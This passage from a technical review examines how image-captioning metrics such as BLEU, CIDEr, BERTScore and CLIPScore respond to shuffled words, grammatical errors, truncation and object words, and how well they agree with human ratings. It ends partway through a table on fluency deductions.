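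CLIPScore represents the whole caption as a single vector, and shuffling the caption seems to move that vector relatively little. *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) found the same weakness when it compared sentences with shuffled copies. CLIPScore failed to score the original higher in 34% of pairs.

BERTScore has the opposite problem. In the replacing test, it gave captions of the wrong image higher scores than captions with half their words replaced. González-Chávez and colleagues concluded that BERTScore favors correct grammar over accuracy. However, they had chosen to rank a fluent caption of the wrong image below a half-random caption of the right one. A metric that separated all four levels perfectly but reversed those two would have a correlation of only 0.75. BERTScore's correlation of 0.557 is therefore low partly because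 it reverses their ranking of the two failures.

González-Chávez and colleagues recommended moving from n-gram scores to BERTScore and CLIPScore. Their results support using the two together, since each responds strongly to damage that the other tends to miss. When they compared three real captioners, every score except BERTScore ranked the M2 Transformer first, although many of its captions looked incomplete.

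### Does CIDEr respond to word order?

A correlation of 0.123 suggests that shuffling has little effect on CIDEr. But when Kilickaya and colleagues moved one phrase in their life-jacket caption, its CIDEr score fell by 40%, while its SPICE score did not change.

A larger experiment, reported in *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2018), also found a substantial drop. The researchers damaged COCO captions in three ways: they permuted the words, replaced words with random ones, or substituted a human caption from another image. They increased the damage in steps, which for substituted captions meant drawing from a progressively wider set of images, starting with the most similar. They set each metric's score for undamaged captions to 1 and averaged its scores over all levels of damage.

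The chart in the conference version, *Learning to Evaluate* (2018), appears to have two panel titles swapped. BLEU-1 stays at exactly 1.000 in the panel labelled as random words, which is only possible if the words are the same and their order has changed. With the labels corrected, these are the average shares of the original score that remained:

| Score | Permuted words | Random words | Caption of another image |
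|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 1.000 | 0.533 | 0.633 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.751 | 0.409 | 0.419 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.519 | 0.266 | 0.203 |
| METEOR | 0.882 | 0.285 | 0.466 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.806 | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| CIDEr-D | 0.724 | 0.265 | 0.108 |
| SPICE | 0.756 | 0.320 | 0.149 |

Permuting words lowered CIDEr-D scores by 28% on average, more than it lowered METEOR, ROUGE-L or SPICE scores. BLEU-4 scores fell the most, by 48%, even though BLEU-4's correlation in the other shuffling test was only 0.135.

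The two experiments seem to disagree because they compare different things. Cui and colleagues compared the average score of a set of captions with the average score of damaged copies of the same captions. The difference between those averages equals the average change per caption, so it doesn't matter that some intact captions scored much higher than others. González-Chávez and colleagues put all the captions into one list. Suppose two intact captions have CIDEr scores of 2.0 and 0.4, and scrambling halves both. The scrambled copy of the first caption, at 1.0, still ranks far above the intact second caption.

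A rough calculation shows how much pooling captions can lower the correlation. If CIDEr-D fell in a straight line as more words moved, an average of 0.724 would mean that a caption keeps 86% of its score with a quarter of its words shuffled, 72% with half and 45% with all of them. An intact caption would then always score higher than its own damaged copies. But the pooled correlation would be only 0.36 if intact captions' scores were spread evenly between zero and some maximum. It would be 0.23 if many scores were low and a few very high (an exponential distribution), which is more plausible for CIDEr. Pooling therefore probably explains most of the gap between the ceiling of 0.94 and the observed 0.123. The rest may come from a wider spread of scores than the calculation assumes, or from a smaller drop in this test.

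An experiment in *BERTHA* (2022), which proposes a learned metric for video captions, supports this explanation. When the words of the captions were shuffled, BLEU's correlation with human ratings fell to around zero in some years of the data, while the other existing metrics kept roughly the same correlation. So shuffling can lower a metric's scores for all the captions and still leave their ranking much the same.

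The pooled test is still useful for comparing two kinds of damage under the same metric. CIDEr's correlations of 0.708 for replacing words and 0.123 for shuffling them use the same intact captions, and they match Cui and colleagues' finding that wrong words lower CIDEr much more than wrong order does. The gap between BERTScore and CIDEr on shuffling is harder to interpret because it depends on how widely each score varies among intact captions as well as on how far shuffling lowers it.

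Published scores are averages over a test set, so the 28% drop is the more relevant figure for judging a captioner. If a captioner's captions lost that much of their CIDEr-D, better content would have to raise the score by 38% to make up the loss. That is a large increase, but mild disorder would lower the score less.

Content can also affect these averages more than fluency does, as in the zebra example. Permuted captions of the right image kept 72% of their CIDEr-D, while fluent captions of other images kept 11%. Permuted captions also kept more of every other score in the table, even BLEU-4, although some of them had only a few words out of place.

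Kilickaya and colleagues tested sensitivity to content more directly, with 15,548 pairs of captions from Flickr30K, another captioning dataset. Each pair had one correct caption and one that either had the wrong person or scene or described a different image with a similar person or scene. CIDEr gave the correct caption the higher score in 81% of pairs, compared with 73% for BLEU and 65% for SPICE. When only the scene was replaced, the figures were 83% for CIDEr and 54% for SPICE, which is barely better than guessing. SPICE is therefore not a reliable measure of content, even though reordering words doesn't affect its score.

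### Word order is not the same as grammar

An English sentence can often be reordered without becoming less fluent, and a caption can be ungrammatical even with its words in the right order. The zebra caption shows how differently BLEU and CIDEr-D treat these two cases. The reference is still "a man is riding a zebra in the snow", the weights are the same as before, and there is no smoothing.

| Caption | Word order | Grammar | BLEU-4 | CIDEr-D |
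|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the snow a man is riding a zebra | Changed | Correct | 0.75 | 6.4 |
| is riding a zebra in the snow a man | Changed | Broken | 0.80 | 8.7 |
| man is riding zebra in snow | Unchanged | Articles missing | 0 | 3.1 |

The second caption is broken English, but it scores higher than the fluent first one on both metrics. Each has one block of words moved, and the score depends on which n-grams this breaks. Cutting the reference after "a man" breaks only sequences near its beginning, which have low weights in CIDEr-D. Cutting it before "in the snow" breaks several sequences that contain "zebra" or "snow". The third caption is terse but fully understandable, yet its CIDEr-D score is only slightly higher than the complete scramble's 2.5, because the missing articles interrupt nearly every long sequence.

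González-Chávez and colleagues cite a 2006 analysis in which Callison-Burch and others found that a single sentence could have around 10⁷³ rearrangements with the same BLEU score. Random shuffling rarely produces these arrangements because it breaks up sequences indiscriminately. We can therefore learn little from random shuffling about a captioner that produces correct phrases but joins them badly.

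Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, separated the effect of grammar from that of word order by replacing chosen words with an unknown-word marker without reordering the rest. They took one human caption for each COCO test image and scored it against the other four. Here BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Words replaced | Share of all words | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr-D | BERTScore |
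|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19.95 | 24.41 | 47.4 | 0.896 | 0.551 |
| Every "people" | 0.61% | 19.53 | 24.24 | 47.0 | 0.878 | 0.547 |
| Every "a" | 16.7% | 9.20 | 20.03 | 34.8 | 0.490 | 0.480 |
| Random content words | 16.7% | 13.63 | 19.58 | 41.7 | 0.500 | 0.413 |

Removing every "a" from the human captions cut CIDEr-D by 45%, although a reader could still work out nearly all of the content. On its own, the word "a" has little or no weight in CIDEr-D, so almost all of this loss must come from the longer word sequences that contain it. Replacing the same number of content words cut CIDEr-D by 44%. Removing "a" lowered BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L more than replacing content words did, while the reverse was true for BERTScore and METEOR.

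Replacing "people" seems harmless by comparison, but the word is also 27 times rarer. For each 1% of words replaced, CIDEr-D fell by about 0.030 for "people" and 0.024 for "a", though a reader would care far more about the replacement of "people". The scores are thus sensitive to grammatical words, but that sensitivity has little to do with how serious the error is.

A serious error can also have little effect on the average score if it is rare in the dataset. When Caglayan and colleagues changed every "woman" to "man", CIDEr-D fell only from 0.896 to 0.889. A captioner that made this mistake might therefore show too small a drop to prompt investigation, although one that stopped using articles would score far lower.

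Caglayan and colleagues also looked for one sentence that would score well as the caption of every image. For COCO they found "A pizza is sitting on top of a table", which had a BLEU-4 of 9.1. Human captions with "a" removed scored almost the same, 9.20, although the pizza sentence had the slight advantage of being scored against five references instead of four. A true caption with a systematic grammatical fault can therefore get no better a BLEU-4 score than a fluent sentence about something else. The difference is much clearer in CIDEr-D, where the pizza sentence scored 0.07 and the captions without "a" scored 0.490.

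### Comparing the drop with human judgment

These tests show whether a score falls, but not how far it should fall. Sai and colleagues tried to establish that by asking 15 people how severe each type of damage was. Their fluency tests for captions and other texts include jumbled words, missing articles or prepositions, spelling errors and verbs that don't agree with their subjects ("He don't know how to bake"). For captions, they also changed genders and attributes, swapped objects ("The tree is standing in front of man"), removed nouns and repeated objects.

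Their measure is the change in the human score minus the change in the metric's score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If damaging a caption lowers the human score from 1.0 to 0.4 but the metric's score only from 1.0 to 0.9, the difference is −0.6 − (−0.1) = −0.5. A negative number means that the metric's score didn't fall enough, and a positive one that it fell too much. Like Cui and colleagues' averages, this compares a sentence with its own damaged copy, so differences between captions can't hide the effect of the damage.

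For captioning, Sai and colleagues found that ViLBERTScore, which uses a model trained on both images and text, was not sensitive to changes in gender, attributes or the order of objects. SPICE and ViLBERTScore had complementary strengths and weaknesses, which they take as a reason to combine metrics. Across the six text-generation tasks they covered, BLEURT and MoverScore, two other scores built on language models, responded well to jumbled words, but BERTScore did not.

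A metric can rank damaged captions correctly and still lower their scores much less than people would, so that finding can be consistent with BERTScore's excellent result on shuffled captions. Zhang and colleagues noticed that BERTScore's values fall in a narrow range. In González-Chávez and colleagues' comparison of real captioners, the weakest had a BERTScore of 0.904 and the strongest 0.940, whereas their CIDEr scores were 0.32 and 1.17. A BERTScore drop of 0.05 would be larger than the difference between those two captioners, but only a tenth of a human penalty of 0.5.

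Zhang and colleagues propose stretching BERTScore's scale by subtracting the typical score for unrelated sentences and dividing by the remaining range. This would bring BERTScore's drops closer to human penalties without changing how it ranks captions. Sai and colleagues' verdict on a metric therefore depends partly on the metric's scale, which doesn't affect a rank correlation.

Their human ratings are also a limited guide to fluency, because raters judged how far the damage would alter the "meaning/essence" of a sentence. "He don't know how to bake" means the same as the correct version, so even someone who thought the grammar was terrible could reasonably give it a low penalty. A metric that ignored the error would then look well calibrated. The tests are more convincing for damage that is meant to change the meaning, such as changing genders or removing objects.

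Sai and colleagues also included harmless edits, such as synonyms and contractions, which should leave a score unchanged. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) applies the same principle to reference-free scores and finds that they change even when people still consider the caption correct.

### Do captioners make these mistakes?

A captioning model generates each word based partly on the words before it, so neighboring words usually fit together. Random shuffling destroys this local order. A learned metric built by Cui and colleagues provides some indirect evidence that captioning models rarely produce anything like a shuffled caption. They trained a classifier to tell human captions from those of three captioning models (NeuralTalk, Show and Tell, and Show, Attend and Tell), then used its estimated probability that a caption was human as the score.

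The model was first trained only on real captions. It became very good at telling people from captioners, but gave human captions with permuted or random words slightly higher scores than intact ones. If the captioners had often jumbled their words, the model would probably have learned to treat jumbled words as a sign of a machine. Cui and colleagues found that people used many more rare words, which was a much easier clue. The model's scores for captions with permuted words fell only after they added damaged captions to the training data. The average was then 0.466, lower than for any of the standard metrics they tested. The need for this extra training suggests that jumbled words weren't typical of these captioners, though vocabulary alone may have been enough to tell them from people. The captioners also predate 2018, and later ones may make different mistakes.

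Shuffling words may still be a reasonable proxy for some ordinary errors. *ABNIRML* (2020) tested search models, which rank documents by relevance, on sentences from English-language fluency tests and on versions corrected by fluent speakers. The models whose rankings changed most when words were shuffled were also the most affected by these real errors. This may not hold for caption scores, because the errors came from human writers and search models perform a different task.

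Shuffling tests are a poor guide to how metrics score a caption that stops too early. If a captioner writes "a man is riding a zebra in the", every n-gram still matches the reference. BLEU-4 is 0.88, lowered only by the brevity penalty, and CIDEr-D is 8.2 under the earlier weights. Both scores are higher than those for the fluent "in the snow a man is riding a zebra". BLEU and CIDEr may differ more when more words are cut. The survey *Video Description* (2018) reports that shortening sentences substantially lowered BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE but had little effect on CIDEr.

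BERTScore's strong response to shuffling doesn't carry over to unfinished text either. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, damaged human translations and summaries in many ways and checked whether the average score fell. BERTScore fell when they removed articles, but its precision and combined score didn't fall when they truncated summaries. The remaining words can still match the reference, so truncation need not lower precision. Recall should fall because some reference words lose their matches, and He and colleagues didn't list recall among the failures.

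Repetition needs its own test. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which SPICE gave high scores to long captions with repeated clauses, a problem that shuffling a caption once can't reveal. A separate fluency check using perplexity may also miss it. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so more predictable text gets a lower value. He and colleagues strung together four-word sequences chosen at random from the ten most frequent in a collection of Wikipedia articles. Under the language model GPT-2, this nonsense had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real Wikipedia paragraphs.

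## Audits of CLIP-based scores

CLIPScore can penalize bad English only as much as CLIP responds to it. OpenAI trained CLIP on batches of images with their captions. Each training step computed the cosine similarity between every image and every caption in the batch, then adjusted the model to raise the similarity of matching pairs and lower that of the others.

### Why CLIP can get by without word order

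CLIP can usually rule out the wrong captions in a training batch from the nouns alone. For the photograph of a man riding a zebra, word order would matter only if the batch also contained something like "a zebra is riding a man in the snow", which hardly anyone writes. *SuperCLIP* (2025) adds that captions that differ so slightly are rare in web data and unlikely to appear in the same batch, so CLIP could learn from them only with extremely large batches.

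A bag-of-words encoder, which gives each word a fixed vector and adds the vectors up, would do well at this task. It would give a caption and its scrambled copy the same vector, and therefore the same CLIPScore.

CLIP responds to word order, but only weakly. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this in CLIP and other models in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. When they shuffled the words of every caption in the COCO and Flickr30K test sets, most models became only slightly worse at matching captions with images. In another test, they gave each model an image, its original caption and four reordered versions. CLIP picked the original 46% of the time on COCO and 59% on Flickr30K, while guessing would give 20%. When choosing between two fluent sentences with reversed roles, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse",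 CLIP was right 63% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

The weakness may lie more in the comparison between image and text than in either vector. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether CLIP could match scenes with two objects to the right caption rather than one with the attributes swapped. It was right between 50% and 56% of the time. Yet a simple classifier could identify which attribute belonged to which object almost perfectly from either the text vector or the image vector alone. The evidence is stronger for images, because when the researchers trained encoders to ignore which attribute went with which object, the classifier still reached 85% on the text vectors but only 66% on the image vectors.

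Spatial relations seem to get lost earlier. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested for information about relations such as "on top of". Plain word counts scored 0.359 and CLIP's text representation scored only 0.066, so CLIP's text encoder had discarded information present in the words.

In González-Chávez and colleagues' shuffling test, RefCLIPScore responded only slightly more to word order than CLIPScore did. Some increase should occur if the text vector keeps structure that the comparison with the image loses, because half of RefCLIPScore compares text with text.

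### What newer encoders have changed

The standard CLIPScore still uses ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues chose in 2021. A better encoder helps only if someone builds a new score on it, and that score would need its own scaling factor, since 2.5 suits only ViT-B/32.

Retraining can make CLIP much more sensitive to word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues added captions with swapped nouns, adjectives or verb phrases to each batch and trained the model to tell them from the originals. Its accuracy at picking the original COCO caption out of five rose from 46% to 86%. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) uses a different method and reports a gain of 21.9% over CLIP on the same kind of test. But *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) finds that training on altered captions often makes a model worse on natural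 data.

Newer general-purpose encoders have improved less. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) made pairs of computer-generated scenes that differ in one respect, such as which of two objects is red. The captions for each pair use the same words in a different order. A model passes only if both correct image-caption matches have higher cosine similarities than both incorrect ones. CLIP passed 1.4% of the time, the SigLIP 2 models 4.5% and 4.8%, and the Perception Encoder models 8.5% and 3.8%.

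Random scores would pass one time in six, so these models did worse than guessing. If the cosine were just the sum of one number for the caption and another for the image, the caption with the larger number would score higher on both images, and the model would fail every pair. A pass rate far below chance therefore suggests that the scores depend more on a general preference for one caption or image than on whether the two match.

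In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) found the same with realistic scenes. They edited one feature at a time, such as the colour of a tin, which changed about 8% of the pixels. All 22 encoders they tested performed at or below chance, although these models had done well on older tests whose images differed in many other ways.

Miranda and colleagues raised the pass rates to between 25% and 56% without retraining anything. They split each caption into phrases and each image into crops, found the best crop for each phrase and averaged the cosines. This is good evidence that a single cosine between two whole vectors is a bottleneck. It's less clear that their method would help with fluency, since it scores short phrases separately and would barely measure how a captioner joins them.

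Bag-of-words behaviour also doesn't fully explain these failures. In *Auto-Comp* (2026), models trained with SigLIP's objective consistently beat those trained with CLIP's, but swapped colours accounted for only 46.9% of the errors in scenes with two objects. Nearly all of these tests use fluent captions, so a model that does better on them wouldn't necessarily penalise missing articles or an unfinished sentence more heavily.

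### How large is a 10% drop?

Charles, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested CLIPScore and PAC-S on 5,000 COCO images in *A Diagnostic Framework for Auditing Reference-Free Vision-Language Metrics*. The further training behind PAC-S added matching image-caption pairs, but these give a model little reason to learn grammar if it can still reject mismatched pairs by their nouns.

These are the average scores for human captions and their altered versions. The last row is for a template sentence, "There is a [object]", which names something in the image.

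| Image and caption | CLIPScore | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|
| Original image and human caption | 0.3077 | 0.8204 |
| Image in black and white | 0.2996 | 0.8110 |
| Words in reverse order | 0.2836 | 0.8015 |
| Words in random order | 0.2769 | 0.7937 |
| "There is a [object]" | 0.2281 | 0.6805 |

Charles and colleagues put the drop for random word order at 10.28% for CLIPScore and 3.29% for PAC-S. (The averages in the table give 10.0% and 3.3%.)

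The CLIPScore column almost certainly contains raw cosines. The first value multiplied by 2.5 is 0.77, close to the 0.785 that Sarto and colleagues reported for LLaVA-1.5's short captions. The PAC-S values seem to include that metric's usual factor of 2. Putting the words in random order lowers the score by 0.031 as a raw cosine, or 0.077 on the usual CLIPScore scale. That drop is nearly three times what LLaVA-1.5 gained by adding 35 words to its captions, so a captioner that produced words in completely random order would probably get a lower CLIPScore.

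The percentage is misleading because it measures the drop against zero. A caption of the wrong picture usually still has a positive cosine, so the useful range starts higher. The audit doesn't report an average for mismatched captions, but that average is presumably between zero and 0.228, the score for a true sentence naming one object. The gap between matching and mismatched captions is then between 0.080 and 0.308, and scrambling removes between 10% and 39% of it. If mismatched captions averaged 0.15, for example, scrambling would remove 20%. The same calculation for PAC-S gives a loss of between 3% and 19%.

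A scrambled human caption therefore keeps at least 60% of its advantage over a caption of the wrong picture. On average, CLIPScore also rates it well above the template sentence, which is true and grammatical but has almost no detail. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the template may name a small object at the edge of the picture.

Charles and colleagues also tested sentences about where things are, with results that fit a bag of words. Take an image in which a bicycle is to the left of a toothbrush:

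| Type of sentence | Example | CLIPScore | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | There is a bicycle left of a toothbrush | 0.2301 | 0.6670 |
| True, reworded | There is a toothbrush right of a bicycle | 0.2337 | 0.6620 |
| False | There is a bicycle right of a toothbrush | 0.2340 | 0.6626 |

Replacing "left" with "right" made the sentence false but raised CLIPScore slightly, and the true rewording raised it by almost the same amount. The metric seems to respond to the wording and hardly at all to the position of the objects. PAC-S fell instead, but also by almost the same amount for the true rewording and the false sentence.

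### Object words and true detail

CLIPScore rises with the number of content words in a human caption (rank correlation 0.211), as does PAC-S (0.149). Charles and colleagues conclude that CLIPScore tends to penalize concise but accurate captions. The correlation does not establish this, because a longer human caption usually also contains more true information, which a captioning score ought to reward.

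In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, Ahmadi and Agrawal took 19,412 COCO images and wrote template sentences that named one, two or three of the objects in each. They then shuffled the words. Besides CLIPScore, they tested UMIC, a reference-free metric trained to tell human captions from altered ones. They rescaled each metric's scores to run from 0 to 1 within each experiment, so the scores below aren't raw cosines or ordinary CLIPScores.

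| Objects named | CLIPScore, intact | CLIPScore, shuffled | PAC-S, intact | PAC-S, shuffled | UMIC, intact | UMIC, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.449 | 0.445 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.205 | 0.139 |
| Two | 0.512 | 0.499 | 0.540 | 0.541 | 0.212 | 0.148 |
| Three | 0.561 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.576 | 0.195 | 0.169 |

Naming a second object raised CLIPScore by 0.063, while shuffling the two-object sentence lowered it by only 0.013. A captioner could therefore scramble its word order and still score higher if it named one more object correctly. This is the clearest evidence so far that content can outweigh fluency in CLIPScore. PAC-S barely changed with shuffling. UMIC, by contrast, scored every intact sentence above every shuffled one, so a reference-free score can penalize bad word order if its developers train it to.

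CLIPScore also varies with the size of the object named. In 24,610 images, sentences naming a large object had an average score of 0.434, compared with 0.396 for sentences naming a small object in the same image. Shuffling the words, so that "There is a pizza" became "A there pizza is", changed these averages by less than 0.01. A captioner might therefore score higher by naming large objects, whether or not they are the most important things to mention.

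All the objects named in these sentences were in the image, so higher scores for naming more of them could still reward accurate detail. Another experiment shows that this is not the full explanation. Ahmadi and Agrawal turned questions and answers about images into sentences such as "The color of the grass is brown", then replaced the answer with a plausible wrong answer, the name of an object in the image, or a random word. The questions were about numbers, times, colours and brands, so an object was never a sensible answer.

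| Final word or phrase | CLIPScore | PAC-S | UMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.501 | 0.576 | 0.487 |
| Plausible wrong answer | 0.474 | 0.527 | 0.242 |
| Object from the image | 0.526 | 0.601 | 0.354 |
| Random word | 0.458 | 0.522 | 0.275 |

CLIPScore and PAC-S both reward object words even when the sentence says nothing true about the object. For a picture with a giraffe in it, the nonsensical sentence "The color of the grass is giraffe" had a CLIPScore of 0.736, compared with 0.405 for the correct sentence. On average, sentences ending with the correct answer scored 0.043 higher than those ending with a random word, and sentences ending with an irrelevant object from the image scored 0.068 higher than those ending with a random word.

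CLIPScore is good at detecting when a caption names an object that isn't in the image, but poor at checking what the caption says about objects that are. Hessel and colleagues tested it on 32,000 pairs of captions, one true and one with a single wrong noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. Ahmadi and Agrawal compared correct answers with a model's wrong answers to the same questions, and CLIPScore failed to score the correct sentence higher in 46% of 38,383 pairs. People failed to prefer the correct sentence in 15% of a sample of 2,000. The model's wrong answers were often things that were in the image, such as when it gave the red of a car as the colour of someone's trousers.

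Negation can reverse a caption's meaning without changing the objects it mentions. The average CLIPScore was 0.457 for correct sentences and 0.450 for negated ones, and the negated sentence scored higher in 41% of pairs. UMIC did no better, at 44%, despite its strong response to word order, so a metric can evidently be sensitive to grammar without capturing what a sentence means.

Shuffling the words in a much larger set of 214,354 sentences lowered the average CLIPScore from 0.469 to 0.450 and PAC-S from 0.548 to 0.539. UMIC fell from 0.400 to 0.211 and failed to score the intact sentence higher in only 9% of pairs, compared with 34% for CLIPScore. Ahmadi and Agrawal rescaled each experiment separately, so we can compare drops between experiments only roughly, but scrambling a whole sentence seems to have lowered CLIPScore less than half as much as replacing one correct answer with a random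 word.

### Score changes unrelated to caption quality

A small change in CLIPScore may have nothing to do with fluency or content. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues edited images in ways that left their captions equally accurate. Flipping an image vertically raised CLIPScore by 6% to 7%, and moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right raised it by more than 8%. PAC-S, UMIC and two other metrics shifted by similar amounts. When people compared 480 original and altered pairs, some with altered captions, most raters called the two versions equally good in 96.6% of cases.

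Single adjectives also changed the score. Adding "African" to a template sentence about an object lowered CLIPScore by 7%, while "American" raised it by about 1%, although the image supported neither word more than the other. "Expensive" lowered it by 6% and "cheap" raised it by 2%. Charles and colleagues found that completely scrambling the word order of a human caption lowered its score by 10%. The baselines differ, but adding one adjective that can't be checked against the image may lower a caption's score more than half as much as scrambling all its words.

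Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often such shifts would reverse the order of two captioners whose scores are 0.7% apart. For moved objects, the estimate was 36% with CLIPScore and 37% with PAC-S. The calculation draws two shifts at random from individual examples and checks whether their difference exceeds 0.007, so these figures don't show how often averages over a test set would reverse. If the shifts were independent and roughly normal, a 36% risk would mean that their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.02. Averaging over 5,000 images would shrink that standard deviation to about 0.0003, and a gap of 0.007 would practically never reverse.

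The reported risks also contain an error. The difference between two random draws from the same distribution is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the risk can't exceed 50%. But the paper reports values above 70% for a gap of 0.3%.

The shifts are more of a problem when they are systematic. Two captioners normally describe the same unedited images, so an object's position affects both scores about equally. Differences in vocabulary don't cancel out this way. If one captioner habitually adds adjectives that tend to lower CLIPScore, its average will be lower however many images are tested. Such a habit could produce a gap of 1% or 2% in CLIPScore even if the two captioners are equally fluent and accurate.

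### Long captions and the 77-token limit

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Two tokens mark the start and end of the text, and CLIPScore uses about three more by putting "A photo depicts" before each caption. That leaves room for around 60 words of ordinary English. Scoring software normally cuts off any text beyond the limit.

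Text after the cut doesn't affect CLIPScore. If a captioner writes 200 words, the last 140 could add accurate details, repeat one phrase, break off mid-sentence or describe objects that aren't there, and the score would be the same. Most of LLaVA-1.5's 50-word captions probably fit within the limit, but CLIPScore can't evaluate the full paragraphs that many newer models write.

A longer limit would bring the rest of the caption into the calculation, but the evidence is mixed on whether the encoder would use it well. *Long Story Short* (2025) concludes that understanding long captions and understanding how their parts fit together reinforce each other. But *SuperCLIP* reports that CLIP models performed worse when richer, machine-written captions entirely replaced the original ones in training. With ordinary contrastive training, a longer caption gives the model more nouns for recognizing the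 right image, so it has even less need for the grammar that connects them.

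## Human ratings of fluency and how the scores agree with them

Researchers usually validate an automatic caption score by calculating its correlation with human ratings of the same captions. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores and ratings follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only the rankings. Kendall's is the easiest to interpret. It is the share of caption pairs that the score and the raters put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a value of 0.44 means that they agree on 72% of pairs.

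A correlation between metric scores and human ratings is evidence about fluency only if the captions differ in fluency and the raters take it into account. Neither of two standard datasets described by Kilickaya and colleagues meets both conditions. Flickr8k has 5,822 captions that three experts rated from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (a perfect description). A retrieval system picked these captions from sentences people wrote, so their grammar is nearly always correct. Composite has 11,985 captions, some written by people and some by captioning models. Some of these may well contain bad grammar, but crowd workers rated them only for correctness and thoroughness.

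Results from Cui and colleagues show that we can learn little about fluency from Flickr8k. BLEU-1, which would stay the same if someone scrambled the words in every caption, has a Kendall correlation of 0.191 with the expert ratings. BLEU-4, whose longer word sequences are supposed to reflect fluency, has 0.206. On a separate set of crowd ratings, BLEU-1 is slightly ahead, at 0.206 against 0.202 for BLEU-4. SPICE ignores syntax by design, yet its correlation of 0.456 with the expert ratings is the highest of any standard score in the comparison.

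New scores still go through the same tests. Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues (2026), in *RIGEL*, propose an LLM judge, a large language model that looks at the image and rates the caption. These are Kendall correlations from their comparison, which also includes FLEUR, an earlier LLM judge:

| Score | Flickr8k experts | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.308 | 0.306 |
| CIDEr | 0.439 | 0.377 |
| CLIPScore | 0.512 | 0.538 |
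| FLEUR | 0.530 | 0.635 |
| RIGEL, without references | 0.599 | 0.643 |

(BLEU's correlation with the Flickr8k experts is higher here than in Cui and colleagues' results, so values are comparable only within one paper.)

The LLM judges are clearly better than BLEU and CIDEr at predicting these ratings, but that may have nothing to do with grammar. RIGEL's prompt lists redundancy, irrelevant information and hallucination as faults to penalize, but doesn't mention grammar. Koyama and colleagues told the raters of their own video dataset to consider fluency, along with descriptiveness and relevance. But the raters gave one mark for all three, so a caption with noticeable grammatical errors can get the same 3 out of 5 as a well-written caption that lacks detail.

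Another way to validate a score is to show people a reference and two candidates and ask which candidate is more similar to the reference. In Kilickaya and colleagues' tests on pairs of machine-written captions, CIDEr agreed with people 66% of the time, BLEU 60% and SPICE 72%. Raters here are also judging similarity, so a grammatical error matters only if it changes what they think the caption means.

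### The 2015 COCO challenge

The 2015 COCO challenge should be a better test, because captioning models wrote the captions and judges could mark them down for bad English. The organizers ranked the entries by the share of captions that judges considered at least as good as a human caption, and by the share that passed a Turing test, in which judges guessed whether a person had written the caption. Ungrammatical captions should do badly on both measures, but so should grammatical captions that get the image wrong, for example by naming the wrong animal.

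The best models beat the human captions on automatic scores, yet they couldn't beat them when people judged the captions, as Kilickaya and colleagues point out. A single comparison like this shows that the scores were wrong about human writing. To see whether they at least ranked the models correctly, Cui and colleagues calculated Pearson correlations across the entries:

| Score | Correlation with the share judged at least as good as a human caption |
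|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.124 |
| BLEU-4 | −0.019 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.090 |
| METEOR | 0.606 |
| CIDEr | 0.438 |
| SPICE | 0.759 |
| Cui and colleagues' learned score | 0.939 |

The correlations with the Turing test results are almost the same, −0.005 for BLEU-4, 0.440 for CIDEr and 0.750 for SPICE.

These correlations are much less precise than they look. The automatic scores come from the validation set, for which only 12 of the 15 teams submitted captions, while the judges rated captions for the test set. With 12 entries, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.8 for CIDEr and from about −0.6 to 0.5 for BLEU-4. The reported p-values also match a calculation with 13 entries rather than 12. If the extra entry was the human captions, it alone could have lowered BLEU-4's correlation a lot, because those captions did much better with judges than on the n-gram scores.

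SPICE agreed well with the judges despite neglecting syntax, so either the entries differed mainly in content or the models with better content also wrote better English. Nobody rated grammar separately, so we can't tell which. Adding damaged captions to the training of Cui and colleagues' learned score raised its agreement with the judges from 0.821 to 0.939. Some of these captions had shuffled words, but others described the wrong image, so we can't credit the improvement to grammar.

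### A rubric with a separate penalty for fluency

Kasai and colleagues rated fluency separately. They took 500 COCO test images, each with one human caption and captions from four models, and shuffled the captions so that raters didn't know who or what had written them. The raters were four of the researchers, including two native English speakers. For each caption, one rater gave the scores and another checked them, and a native speaker always checked the fluency.

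Precision and recall each get a mark from 1 to 5. Precision falls if the caption says something false, and recall falls if it leaves out something important. To avoid punishing one mistake twice, the raters mentally corrected a wrong detail before marking recall. If a caption calls an otter a dog, for example, it loses precision, but the raters treat the otter as mentioned. The total is

total = (precision + recall)/2 − penalties for fluency, conciseness and non-inclusive language

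The researchers initially marked fluency from 1 to 5 as well. They found that most captions were highly fluent, so they switched to deductions:

| Problem | Deduction | Example |
|---|---|---|
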